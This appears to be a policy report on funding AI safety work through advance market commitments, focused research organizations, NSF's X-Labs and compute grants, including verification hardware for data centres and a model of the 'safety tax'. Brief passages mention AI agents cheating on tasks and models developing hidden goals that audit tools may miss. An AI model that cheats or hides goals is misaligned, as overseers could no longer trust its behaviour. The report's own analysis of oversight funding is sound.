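By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting all their doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of these countries, started only in 2017 and at first covered just five states. Uptake did not rise every year. *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (Precision Vaccinations, 2021) covers the programme's final annual report,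 on the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when 60 countries were still using the vaccine.

Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine has immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, preventing the loss of one year of healthy life cost about $83. These figures measure the benefit of the vaccine, and it is harder to determine how much of that benefit came from the AMC.

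### Did the pilot speed up invention?

The evidence that the AMC increased supply is fairly good. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If pneumococcal coverage had caught up only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

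Two outside evaluations also compared the pneumococcal vaccine with other vaccines. The earlier one is Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015). According to the summary on Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, coverage was three to four times as high as it had been for the rotavirus vaccine and the older Hib vaccine at the same stage. The evaluation does not attribute the higher coverage entirely to the AMC, because the World Health Organization had strongly recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began and other programmes were promoting it.

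There is much less evidence that the AMC sped up research. Gavi reports that a second evaluation, finished in 2021, found no evidence that it did so for vaccines already in development. The evaluation did find that the AMC encouraged companies to put several doses in one vial, which made the vaccine cheaper and easier to supply in quantity. It also found that the AMC had shown companies the value of selling this vaccine in poorer countries.

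MSF Access Campaign (2020), the arm of Médecins Sans Frontières that works on access to medicines, is harsher. It accepts that the AMC increased supply, but considers pneumococcal disease the wrong choice from the start because a vaccine already existed. This criticism seems right if the purpose was to test whether an AMC can produce an invention. The Serum Institute's vaccine is the best candidate for an invention that the AMC contributed to, but it also received substantial push funding.

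Kremer and colleagues agree that nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC. They argue that the vaccine does so much good that the programme was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption. This argument supports spending money on the vaccine, but it doesn't show that an AMC was better than an ordinary order for more doses. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, recommends further robustness checks on the paper's estimates.

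Critics also thought the companies charged too much, since $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the funder should care about the lowest price at which companies would take part, because companies also had to pay for factories and feared that richer countries would demand the same discount. Under one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better price than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2. But Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less than $3.50, because both continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90.

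The same reasoning would justify a generous price for a safety product whose benefits greatly exceed its cost, but the argument is weaker in AI safety because nobody can estimate the benefits nearly as well.

### Paying for carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify and Meta, applies a similar method to removing carbon dioxide from the air. It began in 2022 with a $925 million pledge. Most of its money goes into contracts that pay suppliers a fixed price for each ton they remove, after the removal is verified. It also pays some very young companies in advance, which is push funding.

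By 2025 Frontier had signed contracts for more than a million tons of carbon removal, but suppliers had delivered only a small fraction of that. The contracts have helped companies raise money and plan facilities, but it is too early to say whether they will make carbon removal cheap.

Frontier's experience is relevant to safety because its buyers don't use the carbon removal they pay for. A company that buys a ton of removal won't notice if the ton is still in the air, whereas a parent can tell when a clinic has run out of vaccine. Frontier therefore depends on accurate measurement, as would a programme that bought safety audits.

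### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

Britain has used an AMC for AI, though its aim was to build up its chip industry. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) told a House of Lords committee in November 2025 that the government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. In June 2026, the UK government (2026) raised this to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan*, limited the purchase to chips for inference (running a trained model), and promised an award that summer. A further £250 million will buy other specialised hardware.

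The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced the December award of contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Lumai makes processors that compute with light. The chips will go into a new public supercomputer. DSIT expected its first phase to open in early 2028, according to the department's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations to host the machine.

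The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says that the hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware", but gives no figures for speed, price or energy use. The date that "current" refers to could matter a great deal. If ordinary chips improve by 30% a year, a chip 50% better than today's best would be 15% ahead after one year and behind after two. Any AMC in AI needs either a fixed standard, which may become too easy, or one that rises with the market, which makes the developer's income much less certain.

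Researchers will use the supercomputer free of charge, so there is no copayment to show whether they value the new chips. DSIT could run a similar test by comparing how much researchers use the new chips and the machine's ordinary hardware from established suppliers. If researchers queue for the ordinary chips and leave the new ones idle, the specification left out something they need.

It is also unclear how much new work the money will bring about. Two of the companies, Fractile and OLIX, had raised more than £320 million between them by June, over twice the value of the contracts. The government's venture fund has since invested in both, so the state is now their investor as well as their customer. The investment may help the companies survive, but it gives officials a reason to be lenient when they test the chips.

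All three winners appeared in the June plan as leading British firms. They may well have been the best candidates, but their selection fits a warning from Kremer and colleagues that politics favours products close to market, because companies with such products lobby for them and politicians want quick results. The researchers suggest launching several AMCs together, some for products that are nearly ready and others for those further from market.

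The British programme shows that a government can go from announcement to signed AMC contracts for AI hardware in about a year. Nobody will know whether the contracts produce better chips until the companies deliver.

It has little to do with safety so far. The government's stated aims are jobs, growth and a secure national supply, and making inference cheaper is capability research. Fractile's chief executive says the AI Security Institute will be able to use the chips, which would help it run more tests, but cheaper chips also help everyone else run more AI. The June plan also contains £18 million of push funding for hardware security research, including chips designed to prevent common attacks on a computer's memory. The chip contracts are worth about eight times as much.

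A government could still use such purchases for safety. The plan mentions setting security expectations for the systems the government buys. The next purchase, of £250 million, could, for example, require chips that let an outside inspector check what they are running. This might be much cheaper than creating a separate market for safety hardware, because the government intends to buy the chips anyway.

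### Devices that check what a data centre is running

Delaney suggests that a funder promise to buy verification hardware, which amounts to an advance market commitment (AMC). A government could use such hardware to check, for instance, whether a data centre is secretly training a model in breach of an agreement. One possible device would sit on the cables between servers and record random samples of the traffic. An inspector could then repeat part of the computation on trusted chips and check whether the result matched the operator's report.

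The operator has little reason to want this device. Its users are governments or rival companies that doubt the operator's word, and they will need it only if there is a law or an agreement to enforce. But governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement they can't verify, and companies won't develop the device without a market. An AMC could break this deadlock by paying for the device before the agreement exists.

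A government would then need somewhere to use the devices. It could start with its own supercomputers, but they are small. The full British machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 30 megawatts could power about 20,000 chips. With eight chips to a server and one device per server, that makes 2,500 devices. The developer in the earlier example needed an order for 20,000, so with only 2,500 the margin would have to rise from £4,000 to £32,000 per device. A single private data centre with 100,000 chips would need 12,500 devices, so a group of governments that could require private operators to install them would pay far less for each one.

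The copayment should come from whoever relies on the results. Asking the operator to pay would mostly measure how much it dislikes inspection.

A funder could write much of the specification now. The specification could require the device to detect, within a week, a hidden training run that uses more than 1% of the chips, to slow normal work by less than 2%, and to reveal nothing about the model's contents. Resistance to tampering is harder to specify, because a hostile government may know attacks that the test team doesn't. The funder could hold back part of each payment until the device has survived a year or two of attempts to defeat it.

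Such a specification would probably last several years if it described what the device must detect, not how. The device itself would become outdated sooner, because each generation of chips brings faster connections between servers. The contract should therefore require the developer to supply updated versions at a capped price, as the vaccine makers had to keep supplying doses.

### Data centres that can run models but not train them

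Converting data centres to inference only would mean slowing the connections between groups of chips. This should hurt training far more than inference, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a user's question. If governments ever agreed to limit training, companies could still earn money from the models they already had.

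Few companies would convert a data centre voluntarily, because they could no longer choose the more profitable use. The customers would be governments acting under an agreement, or companies complying with a law. Until such an agreement or law exists, an AMC could sensibly pay for a few demonstrations but not for thousands of conversions.

Independent engineers would test the conversion by trying to train a model in the converted data centre. It would pass if training took at least a hundred times as long while inference slowed by less than 5%. This specification could go out of date quickly. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a converted data centre could do a large part of the work and send the results elsewhere. Researchers are also finding ways to train with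 less communication between chips.

Hardware designed for inference might make conversion easier. The chips Britain has ordered may turn out to be poor at training, but the government is paying for performance and has not asked for chips that cannot train. If it wanted such chips, it would have to specify and test for that separately.

A ten-year commitment would be too risky here. A funder could instead commit for two or three years and have outside engineers attempt the training again before each payment. This would limit the funder's loss if the method stopped working, but it would give the developer less time to recover its costs.

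### Audit and interpretability tools

State AI institutes, independent auditors and insurers would use tools for examining models because they need to know how a model behaves. AI companies would use them to find faults before their customers do. A copayment would work well for these buyers, because an auditor who won't pay a tenth of a tool's price probably doesn't find it useful.

Paying per copy makes little sense for software, since extra copies cost almost nothing to produce. The funder could top up the fee for each audit instead. Suppose again that a tool costs £20 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working, and that each audit brings the developer £40,000 above its costs. The funder then has to support 2,000 audits. At 200 audits a year, that would take ten years, much longer than most AI tools stay useful. The funder could shorten the period by paying more per audit, but the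 contract would begin to resemble a prize.

Some audit tools are easy to specify, such as one that keeps a tamper-proof record of everything an AI agent does, or one that reruns a company's safety tests to check that the published results are correct. These tools will probably remain useful even as models change. They are also the tools that companies or their customers may pay for without help, so the funder should top up payments only for audits that would not otherwise happen, such as those of models whose developers cannot afford one.

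Interpretability is much harder. A funder can't require a tool to show what a model is "really thinking", because nobody knows how to check the answer. The funder can test whether the tool finds behaviour that engineers have planted in a model, but a tool that passes may still miss goals that a model developed during ordinary training. A method that works on today's models may also fail on the next design. Grants are a better way to pay for this research until somebody has a prototype that auditors want to use. An AMC could then help turn the prototype into a reliable product and spread its use, which is closer to what the vaccine pilot achieved.

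## Focused research organizations

An advance market commitment suits a product that somebody will use and pay at least a little for. Many things that safety researchers need, such as free software for studying what happens inside AI models, have no paying customer. A government can pay for them directly by funding a focused research organization (FRO), a temporary non-profit with a full-time team and one technical goal.

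### Too big for a university, too unprofitable for a start-up

Suppose a tool for examining AI models would cost $30 million to build and would save 400 research groups $40,000 a year each for five years. The total saving would be $80 million, so the tool is well worth building. But a start-up that charged $10,000 a year and signed up half of the groups would earn only $10 million over those five years. A university group with a grant of $500,000 a year would need 60 years to receive $30 million.

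Universities also have the wrong incentives for this kind of work. Doctoral students need papers to get jobs, and professors need them to win their next grant, so spending two years making software reliable does little for their careers. Bigger grants shared among several professors don't necessarily help. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* argues that the research centres American agencies already fund have mostly been loose collaborations between professors, without the clear leadership and full-time staff of a single organization.

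### The life of an FRO

The founders start with a goal that an outsider can check, such as letting any researcher look inside the hundred most-used open models through a web browser within five years. "Improve interpretability" would be too vague.

They then hire scientists, engineers and managers who work on nothing else. An organization with 20 staff, at $300,000 a year each for pay, equipment and computing, would cost $30 million over five years. This is a fairly typical size. *NSF Experiments With New Kind of Science Funding* gives three to seven years as the usual length, and budgets generally run to tens of millions of dollars.

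Milestones let the funder see whether the team is making enough progress. In this example, the tool might have to work on one small model after a year and have a hundred regular users after three. If the team misses a milestone badly, the funder can change the plan or stop paying.

Everyone knows from the start that the FRO will close or turn into something else, so staff don't have to spend time raising money for the next decade, and the funder doesn't end up supporting an institution that has finished its job. But any software the FRO builds will still need maintenance after it closes. If that takes three of the 20 staff, it will cost $900,000 a year. Unless the funder finds a university, company or foundation to take this on, a $30 million tool could become useless within a few years.

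### What FROs have produced

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organizations in 2020. They wanted American government agencies to fund them, but philanthropists funded them first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) reports that the non-profit Convergent Research has since launched ten, with hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, an average of at least $20 million each.

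The article lists three results: the largest map yet of which drugs act on which targets in the body, a global atlas for removing carbon dioxide by making seawater more alkaline, and a 27-fold cut in the cost of measuring the proteins in a sample. Another FRO, Mothra, has built a telescope array. The Lean FRO, which started in 2023 with a five-year plan, develops the proof-checking language Lean.

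These are the kinds of tools and datasets that FROs promised, and ten organizations in about five years is a respectable start. It is much harder to say whether the money would have achieved less elsewhere. Daniel Correa, the article's author, helped promote the FRO idea in 2020. He gives no cost or completion time for any of the three results and mentions no FRO that missed its goal. Nobody has compared FROs with similar projects that universities or companies ran on the same budget.

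Correa also cites an older success, the institute that the philanthropist Paul Allen started in 2003 with $100 million to map where genes are active in the mouse brain. The institute completed the map, and later federal brain research relied on it. But people looking for precedents are more likely to remember institutes that succeeded than ones that failed. The Allen Institute also still exists, so although it had the goal and team of an FRO, it did not have the planned closing date.

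His other example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds outstanding scientists instead of particular projects. Research by the economist Pierre Azoulay found that this support contributed significantly to novel work. That is evidence for stable funding, but the scientists were free to change direction, and an FRO gives up much of that freedom by committing to one goal.

### X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is now trying something similar on a much larger scale. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) describes the programme as NSF first announced it, under the name Tech Labs, when each award would be worth $10–50 million a year for at least four years. By May 2026, when NSF invited the first proposals, it had renamed the programme X-Labs and set aside $1.5 billion for it over ten years.

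For *A New Model for Science Funding*, Ruiz (2026) interviewed Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and earlier helped set up the US government's AI institute. Russell describes the approach as betting on teams instead of projects. Each team starts with a trial of about nine months, during which it must make enough progress to take NSF "from disbelief to doubt".

During the trial, a team can receive up to $1.5 million. It writes a plan for its management, patents and milestones, and submits small, medium and large budgets so that NSF can see what extra money would buy. NSF then decides which teams go ahead. Those teams get $10–50 million a year for two to three years and can win a second award after another review, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. As of July, NSF had not given applicants the criteria for passing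 the trial.

A university can host a team during the trial, but the team must become independent afterwards. NSF expects each lab to control its own money, hiring and patents, and to make decisions "in days not weeks". Leaders must work full-time. NSF also bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior roles, even if they hold a second citizenship. That would hurt an AI safety lab more than most, because many AI researchers in the United States are Chinese citizens.

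NSF pays for each milestone only after the team has met it, so X-Labs has an element of pull funding. This protects taxpayers but may leave a new non-profit short of cash. A lab that spends $20 million a year and gets paid every three months has to find $5 million before the first payment arrives. NSF can reduce the problem by setting some easy early milestones, such as the meeting required in the first month of the trial.

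X-Labs differs from the FRO model in two ways that matter for safety. NSF wants technology that private investors will eventually take over, whereas many FROs build things that will never earn money. The labs also have a less definite end, since a successful one might close, find other funders or receive a third award. *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, from IFP, the think tank that proposed the X-Labs name, recommended a firm limit on the share of labs that could renew their funding.

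### Five topics, none of them AI safety

By November 2026 NSF had announced five topics.

| Topic | What NSF wants | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | New kinds of scientific instruments | None |
| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | Parts that carry information between quantum devices | None |
| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems | Robots and sensors that learn and act in the real world | Slight, but mostly capability research |
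| From Sequence to Function | Proteins and genomes that behave as designed | Teams must assess biological risks |
| Computation at the Limit of Physics | Computing that uses far less energy | None, and cheaper computing is capability research |

The third topic, which NSF called "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems" in September, comes closest. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* summarises the call for proposals, whose examples include swarms of machines that learn together and robots that adapt when they lose their connection. One example that could count as safety research is training data that prepares robots for the variety of the real world, including the people in it.

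The biology call requires each team to explain how it will handle biosafety and biosecurity, including research that could make an organism more dangerous. NSF could likewise ask every robotics team to explain how a person would stop its machines. This would cost little and would bring some safety work into a programme that otherwise has almost none.

In November, NSF's programme page did not yet list any selected teams. NSF had planned to start the first trials in December. Proposals for the robotics topic are due on 7 January 2027 and those for the biology topic on 8 February.

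NSF has also asked the public to suggest further topics, so it could still add AI safety. The programme excludes technologies that already attract a lot of private investment and projects that mainly build a testbed. A secure environment for testing AI agents would probably be excluded as a testbed, even though several research groups could share it. NSF also wants more than papers and datasets, so a team that offered only a new set of safety tests would have a weak case.

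### The dispute over public funding

Some scientists fear that X-Labs will take money from university research. Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* reports concern that NSF could pay for it by cutting its existing research divisions by as much as 30%. Neal Lane, who once led NSF and called the initiative a "terrible idea", thinks the Trump administration wants to move money from basic research into an experiment. The timing adds to the suspicion, as R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* notes that the launch came while NSF faced a proposed budget cut of more than half and was awarding ordinary grants much more slowly.

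Correa replies that the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology division, which Congress created to try new approaches, and that it amounts to about 2% of NSF's research budget. The arithmetic mostly supports him. X-Labs averages $150 million a year, which at 2% implies a total research budget of about $7.5 billion. A 30% cut to that budget would free $2.25 billion a year, fifteen times what X-Labs costs. X-Labs therefore can't be the main reason for cuts of that size across the agency.

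But spending may be uneven. NSF originally expected to fund one or two labs per topic after the trial. If it funded two labs on each of five topics at the maximum award, the ten labs would cost $500 million a year, nearly 7% of the research budget, and would use up the $1.5 billion in three years. The technology division could also have given its money to universities in another form. For AI safety, X-Labs could do harm by reducing the university grants that now pay for work on robustness and interpretability while funding no safety labs.

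Azoulay, whose study of medical research grants found that public money led to more private patents, raises a different objection in a 2026 essay in *Science*. He doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. Correa calls the essay "a careful case for skepticism", but answers that the government has often expanded things that philanthropists tried first, as when the National Institutes of Health followed the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in funding exceptional researchers. He also thinks the public can hold X-Labs to account if NSF pays by results and publishes what each lab received and produced.

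There are good reasons to share Azoulay's doubt, even if his own argument is wrong. A foundation can back an unusual team and quietly drop it a year later, but an agency that gives one lab $50 million a year will find it embarrassing to admit a mistake, and the lab's local politicians will probably object to closing it. NSF is poorly placed to resist pressure now because it has no confirmed director and the administration dismissed its entire governing board in April. Caleb Watney of IFP, who supports the programme, accepts that larger awards make it more important to choose the right team. He told Zhang that X-Labs is a true experiment only if there is "some way for the thing to fail".

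NSF describes its plan as an experiment, with the hypothesis that independent, full-time teams will develop breakthrough technologies faster. Testing this would require a comparison group. NSF could follow the teams that narrowly miss selection and see what they achieve with other funding. But with perhaps ten winners spread over five very different fields, the comparison would be more useful for learning why labs fail than for measuring an average effect.

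A government could also ask an existing laboratory to do the work. Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026), in *Debate*, disagree about whether America's national laboratories can change enough to do what new institutions promise, though Cabana is the most hopeful of the three. A national laboratory has obvious advantages for safety research that needs secret information or very large computers, and it already has offices and a payroll system.

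### Safety work that fits an FRO

Rewriting insecure software is probably the best fit for an FRO. Much of the world's basic software is in C and C++, which let programmers make mistakes in handling a computer's memory. Google and Microsoft have each traced about 70% of their serious security flaws to such mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust rule out most of them. IFP's 2025 proposal for a "Great Refactor" would give an FRO $100 million to use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust by 2030.

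The goal is easy to measure, but lines of code are a weak milestone. A translated program could pass its tests and still behave differently in a case the tests missed, just as some AI-written repairs in the study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge passed automatic checks but failed human review. The volunteers who maintain the original software also have to accept the new version, and some don't know Rust. A better milestone would be the number of translated lines that people use a year later.

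Little of the funding for this work would go toward raising the pay of existing safety researchers. An FRO could add people to the field by hiring specialists in programming languages and security, most of whom don't work on AI safety. A new interpretability FRO, by contrast, would have to recruit many of its staff from the few groups that already do interpretability.

Shared interpretability tools could be worth funding if they help other researchers in the field. In 2024 NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers elsewhere run experiments on the internals of large open models without buying the chips. Interpretability methods fall out of use quickly, so an FRO should build something like this, which works with many methods, rather than a polished tool for the method that is currently most popular.

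Evaluation datasets are a harder case. They take careful, unglamorous work, and companies shouldn't write all the tests for their own products. But a fixed set of questions soon becomes too easy or leaks into models' training data. An FRO that spent five years on one dataset might finish it long after it stopped being useful. It would do better to develop a cheap way to produce new tests, then hand it to a state AI institute that can keep using it.

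Some existing safety organizations resemble FROs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, and it has since received a grant from Britain's Alignment Project. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Such a system might estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Transluce, founded in 2024, builds open tools for understanding how AI models behave.

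| | One checkable goal | Independent full-time team | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Refactor (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2030 |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Yes | No, a university runs it | Only the end of its grant |
| Transluce | No, a broad programme | Yes | No |
| LawZero | Partly, since success is hard to define | Yes | No |

Only the Great Refactor meets the whole definition, which isn't a criticism of the others. LawZero works on safety by design, one of the areas that Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to neglect. Nobody knows whether its approach will succeed or how long it will take, so a fixed deadline would push it towards whatever it could finish in time. A government that wants to support research like this should fund an institute and accept that its goal may change.

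### Whether a five-year goal can last

A team that chose a five-year AI goal at the end of 2021 did so a year before ChatGPT came out. Suppose a goal has a 20% chance each year of becoming pointless, because the technology has changed or a company has already solved the problem. The chance that it still matters after five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The funder can limit the waste by checking every year whether the goal is still worth pursuing. If the FRO costs $10 million a year, a firm five-year commitment costs $50 million. If the funder can stop at the end of any year in which the goal is no longer worth pursuing, the expected cost falls to about $34 million. But good people may not leave a secure job for an organization that could close in twelve months. A guarantee of six months' pay after an early closure would remove some of that risk, and for 20 people it would cost far less than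 the $16 million saved.

NSF's fairly flexible rules let labs change their technical approach without permission, ask to renegotiate milestones, and move on if they finish early. Russell told Ruiz that nobody knows what the world will look like in five or ten years, so it is better to try many kinds of organization than to perfect one. But if a lab can renegotiate every milestone it is about to miss, payment by results has little effect. NSF could let labs change their methods freely but require outside review before they change the purpose.

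The selection process is slow. First-round teams applied in July 2026 for trials due to begin in December. At the same pace, a robotics team that applies in January 2027 will start its main work around March 2028 and finish its first award in 2030 or 2031. Many safety problems with AI agents will have changed by then. In Britain, ARIA has already had to change its main AI safety programme's plan partway through.

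Some goals become more valuable as AI improves. When the Lean FRO began, few people outside mathematics needed computer-checked proofs. AI models now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so a reliable checker matters much more. Translating old code has also become more valuable, because better models make each line cheaper to rewrite and make flaws in the old code easier for attackers to find. Funders can ask whether a much more capable model would make a proposal's result more useful or unnecessary.

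AI may also reduce the need for FROs. They are meant for projects that need more engineering than a university group can manage, and coding agents now do much of that engineering. A professor with three students and enough computing power could perhaps build the $30 million tool for a small fraction of the price. FROs would then make the most sense for work that agents can't easily do, such as building hardware, persuading hundreds of software maintainers to adopt new code, or keeping a service running for thousands of users.

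## Grants of computing power

A professor who relies on coding agents instead of a large staff still has to pay for the agents and the chips that run the experiments. A compute grant covers those costs directly. Governments often own the machines already or can buy computing time in bulk, while a university group may not be able to rent enough chips to study large models.

### What researchers receive

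Researchers can use time on a public supercomputer to train a model, alter one, or record what happens inside it as it runs. This time is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculations. Cloud credits pay for time on similar machines from a commercial provider such as Microsoft.

Credits for a company's models are more restrictive. Researchers can send questions and tasks to some of the most capable systems, but they generally can't see the internal calculations. They can use the credits to test whether an agent cheats on its tasks. To study the inside of a model, or to train one with a deliberate flaw, they need an open model and enough chips to run it.

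An open model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A researcher needs at least ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Training takes far more computing power. Meta used about 1.5 million GPU-hours to train the smallest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The Taiwanese technology site TechNews (2026) describes an American award of at least four NVIDIA servers for at least a month. At eight GPUs per server, the minimum award comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for many experiments on existing models but less than 2% of what Meta used to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model.

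A compute grant works much like cash if it is smaller than what the group already planned to spend on computing. If a group was going to spend £200,000 on cloud computing and receives £150,000 in credits, it can do the same computing and spend the £150,000 it saves on something else. If it receives £500,000 in credits and uses them all, it does at least £300,000 worth of extra computing, so only the larger grant pushes it towards research that needs a lot of chips.

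### The safety tax

AI developers also want cheap compute, but subsidising them is riskier than subsidising a university because they compete to build the most capable system. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of compute affects safety. Their model depends on the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

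Each developer in the model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. As in the contest model for prizes, its chance of winning is its share of a total, here the total performance of all developers. The winner collects a reward unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody collects anything and every developer bears a cost. In words, the two main equations are:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

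safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of not causing one. A and B measure how productive a developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β are the elasticities of safety and performance with respect to the compute used for each. If α is 0.5, for example, 1% more compute for safety raises safety by about 0.5%.

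The size of the safety tax is θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. It can be close to zero or negative if customers will buy only safe products. Jensen and colleagues give driverless cars as an example.

### Why a subsidy for everyone can make AI less safe

If the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute raises safety if, and only if:

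θ > α / β

Cheaper compute can lower safety. It leads developers to buy more compute for safety, but also to build more capable systems, which are harder to make safe, and the second effect can be larger than the first.

In an example where α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Two developers each start with a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. A subsidy then makes compute so cheap that both quadruple their use of it for performance and for safety.

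| | Low safety tax (θ = 0.5) | High safety tax (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in performance | × 2 | × 2 |
| Effect of the extra safety compute on safety | × 2 | × 2 |
| Effect of the higher performance on safety | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 4 |
| Odds that one developer avoids a disaster (9 to 1 before) | 12.7 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Chance that both avoid one (81% before) | 86% | 67% |

With the high safety tax, the risk of a disaster rises from 19% to 33%, even though both developers use four times as much compute for safety. The example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when developers can change the split, as real developers could.

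They don't estimate θ for real systems, but they cite 2022 research by Bai and colleagues in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got bigger. If α and β are therefore about equal, the outcome depends on whether θ is above 1, which probably differs from one risk to another. In the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models were better at avoiding common misconceptions but also scored higher on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Cheaper compute could reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

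### Subsidies for careful developers

A government could instead offer cheap compute only to developers that take safety seriously. This does not always help, because their rivals react.

Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a subsidy lets the careful one reduce its risk to 8%. The other cuts corners to keep up, and its risk rises to 15%. The chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 81% to 78%. But if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the overall risk falls from 10% to 9.4%.

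Jensen and colleagues similarly find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve is better than subsidising its rival, provided that their beliefs are far enough apart. With a smaller gap, it can be better to subsidise the less careful developer. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful one isn't always better, even when the gap is large.

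They also try defining a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. In many cases it is then better to subsidise the *less* careful developer. A comfortable lead gives that developer less reason to cut corners, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

When the safety tax is fairly high, subsidising the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than helping the weaker one catch up, because a close race puts more pressure on both. When the safety tax is very high, a moderate subsidy to either developer reduces safety.

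In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because nobody else can compete and the developer can be careful without losing the race. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. A company that also earns more from a more powerful system would keep improving performance after its rivals gave up. The subsidy would also have to be enormous, given how much the biggest technology companies already spend.

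These results come from solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, and Jensen and colleagues describe them as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. The model also leaves out researchers and data, and developers can't enter or leave the race. It is best read as a warning against assuming that helping a careful company improves safety.

University safety researchers mostly avoid the problem because they aren't racing to release a powerful model. For companies, a government could attach conditions to the compute, a possibility that Jensen and colleagues leave for later work. In the example with the high safety tax, suppose the conditions kept each developer's compute for performance at its old level while its compute for safety still quadrupled. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster would then rise from 9:1 to 18:1, instead of falling to 4.5:1. The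 government would also need to see how each company used its own chips, or the company could move them from safety to performance.

### The American schemes

The largest American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. It started in January 2024 as a pilot due to expire in January 2026, but according to GovExec (2026), NSF is now making it a permanent part of its AI research infrastructure. Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports that the supercomputer center will run a new operations center with a $35 million award over five years. The operations center will coordinate the organizations that supply computing, train users, and run the portal through which researchers apply.

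NAIRR pools computers, credits and data from 13 other federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. The grants website Granted AI, in *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, puts its capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 quintillion calculations a second, allocated monthly. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it would equal roughly 3,800 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. But the chipmaker Cerebras alone pledged up to four exaFLOPS to the pilot, so the figure must leave out some contributions or count a different kind of arithmetic.

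One of NAIRR's four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF's description of the programme doesn't give the share of projects that pursue it. The partners' pledges give a rough idea of their priorities. Those with a dollar value add up to about $57 million, including $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft. The only one of these reserved for safety is OpenAI's pledge of up to $1 million in model credits, and it also covers evaluations and research on AI's effects on society. That is less than 2% of the total, though researchers can use some of the other pledges for safety too. Anthropic pledged access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change.

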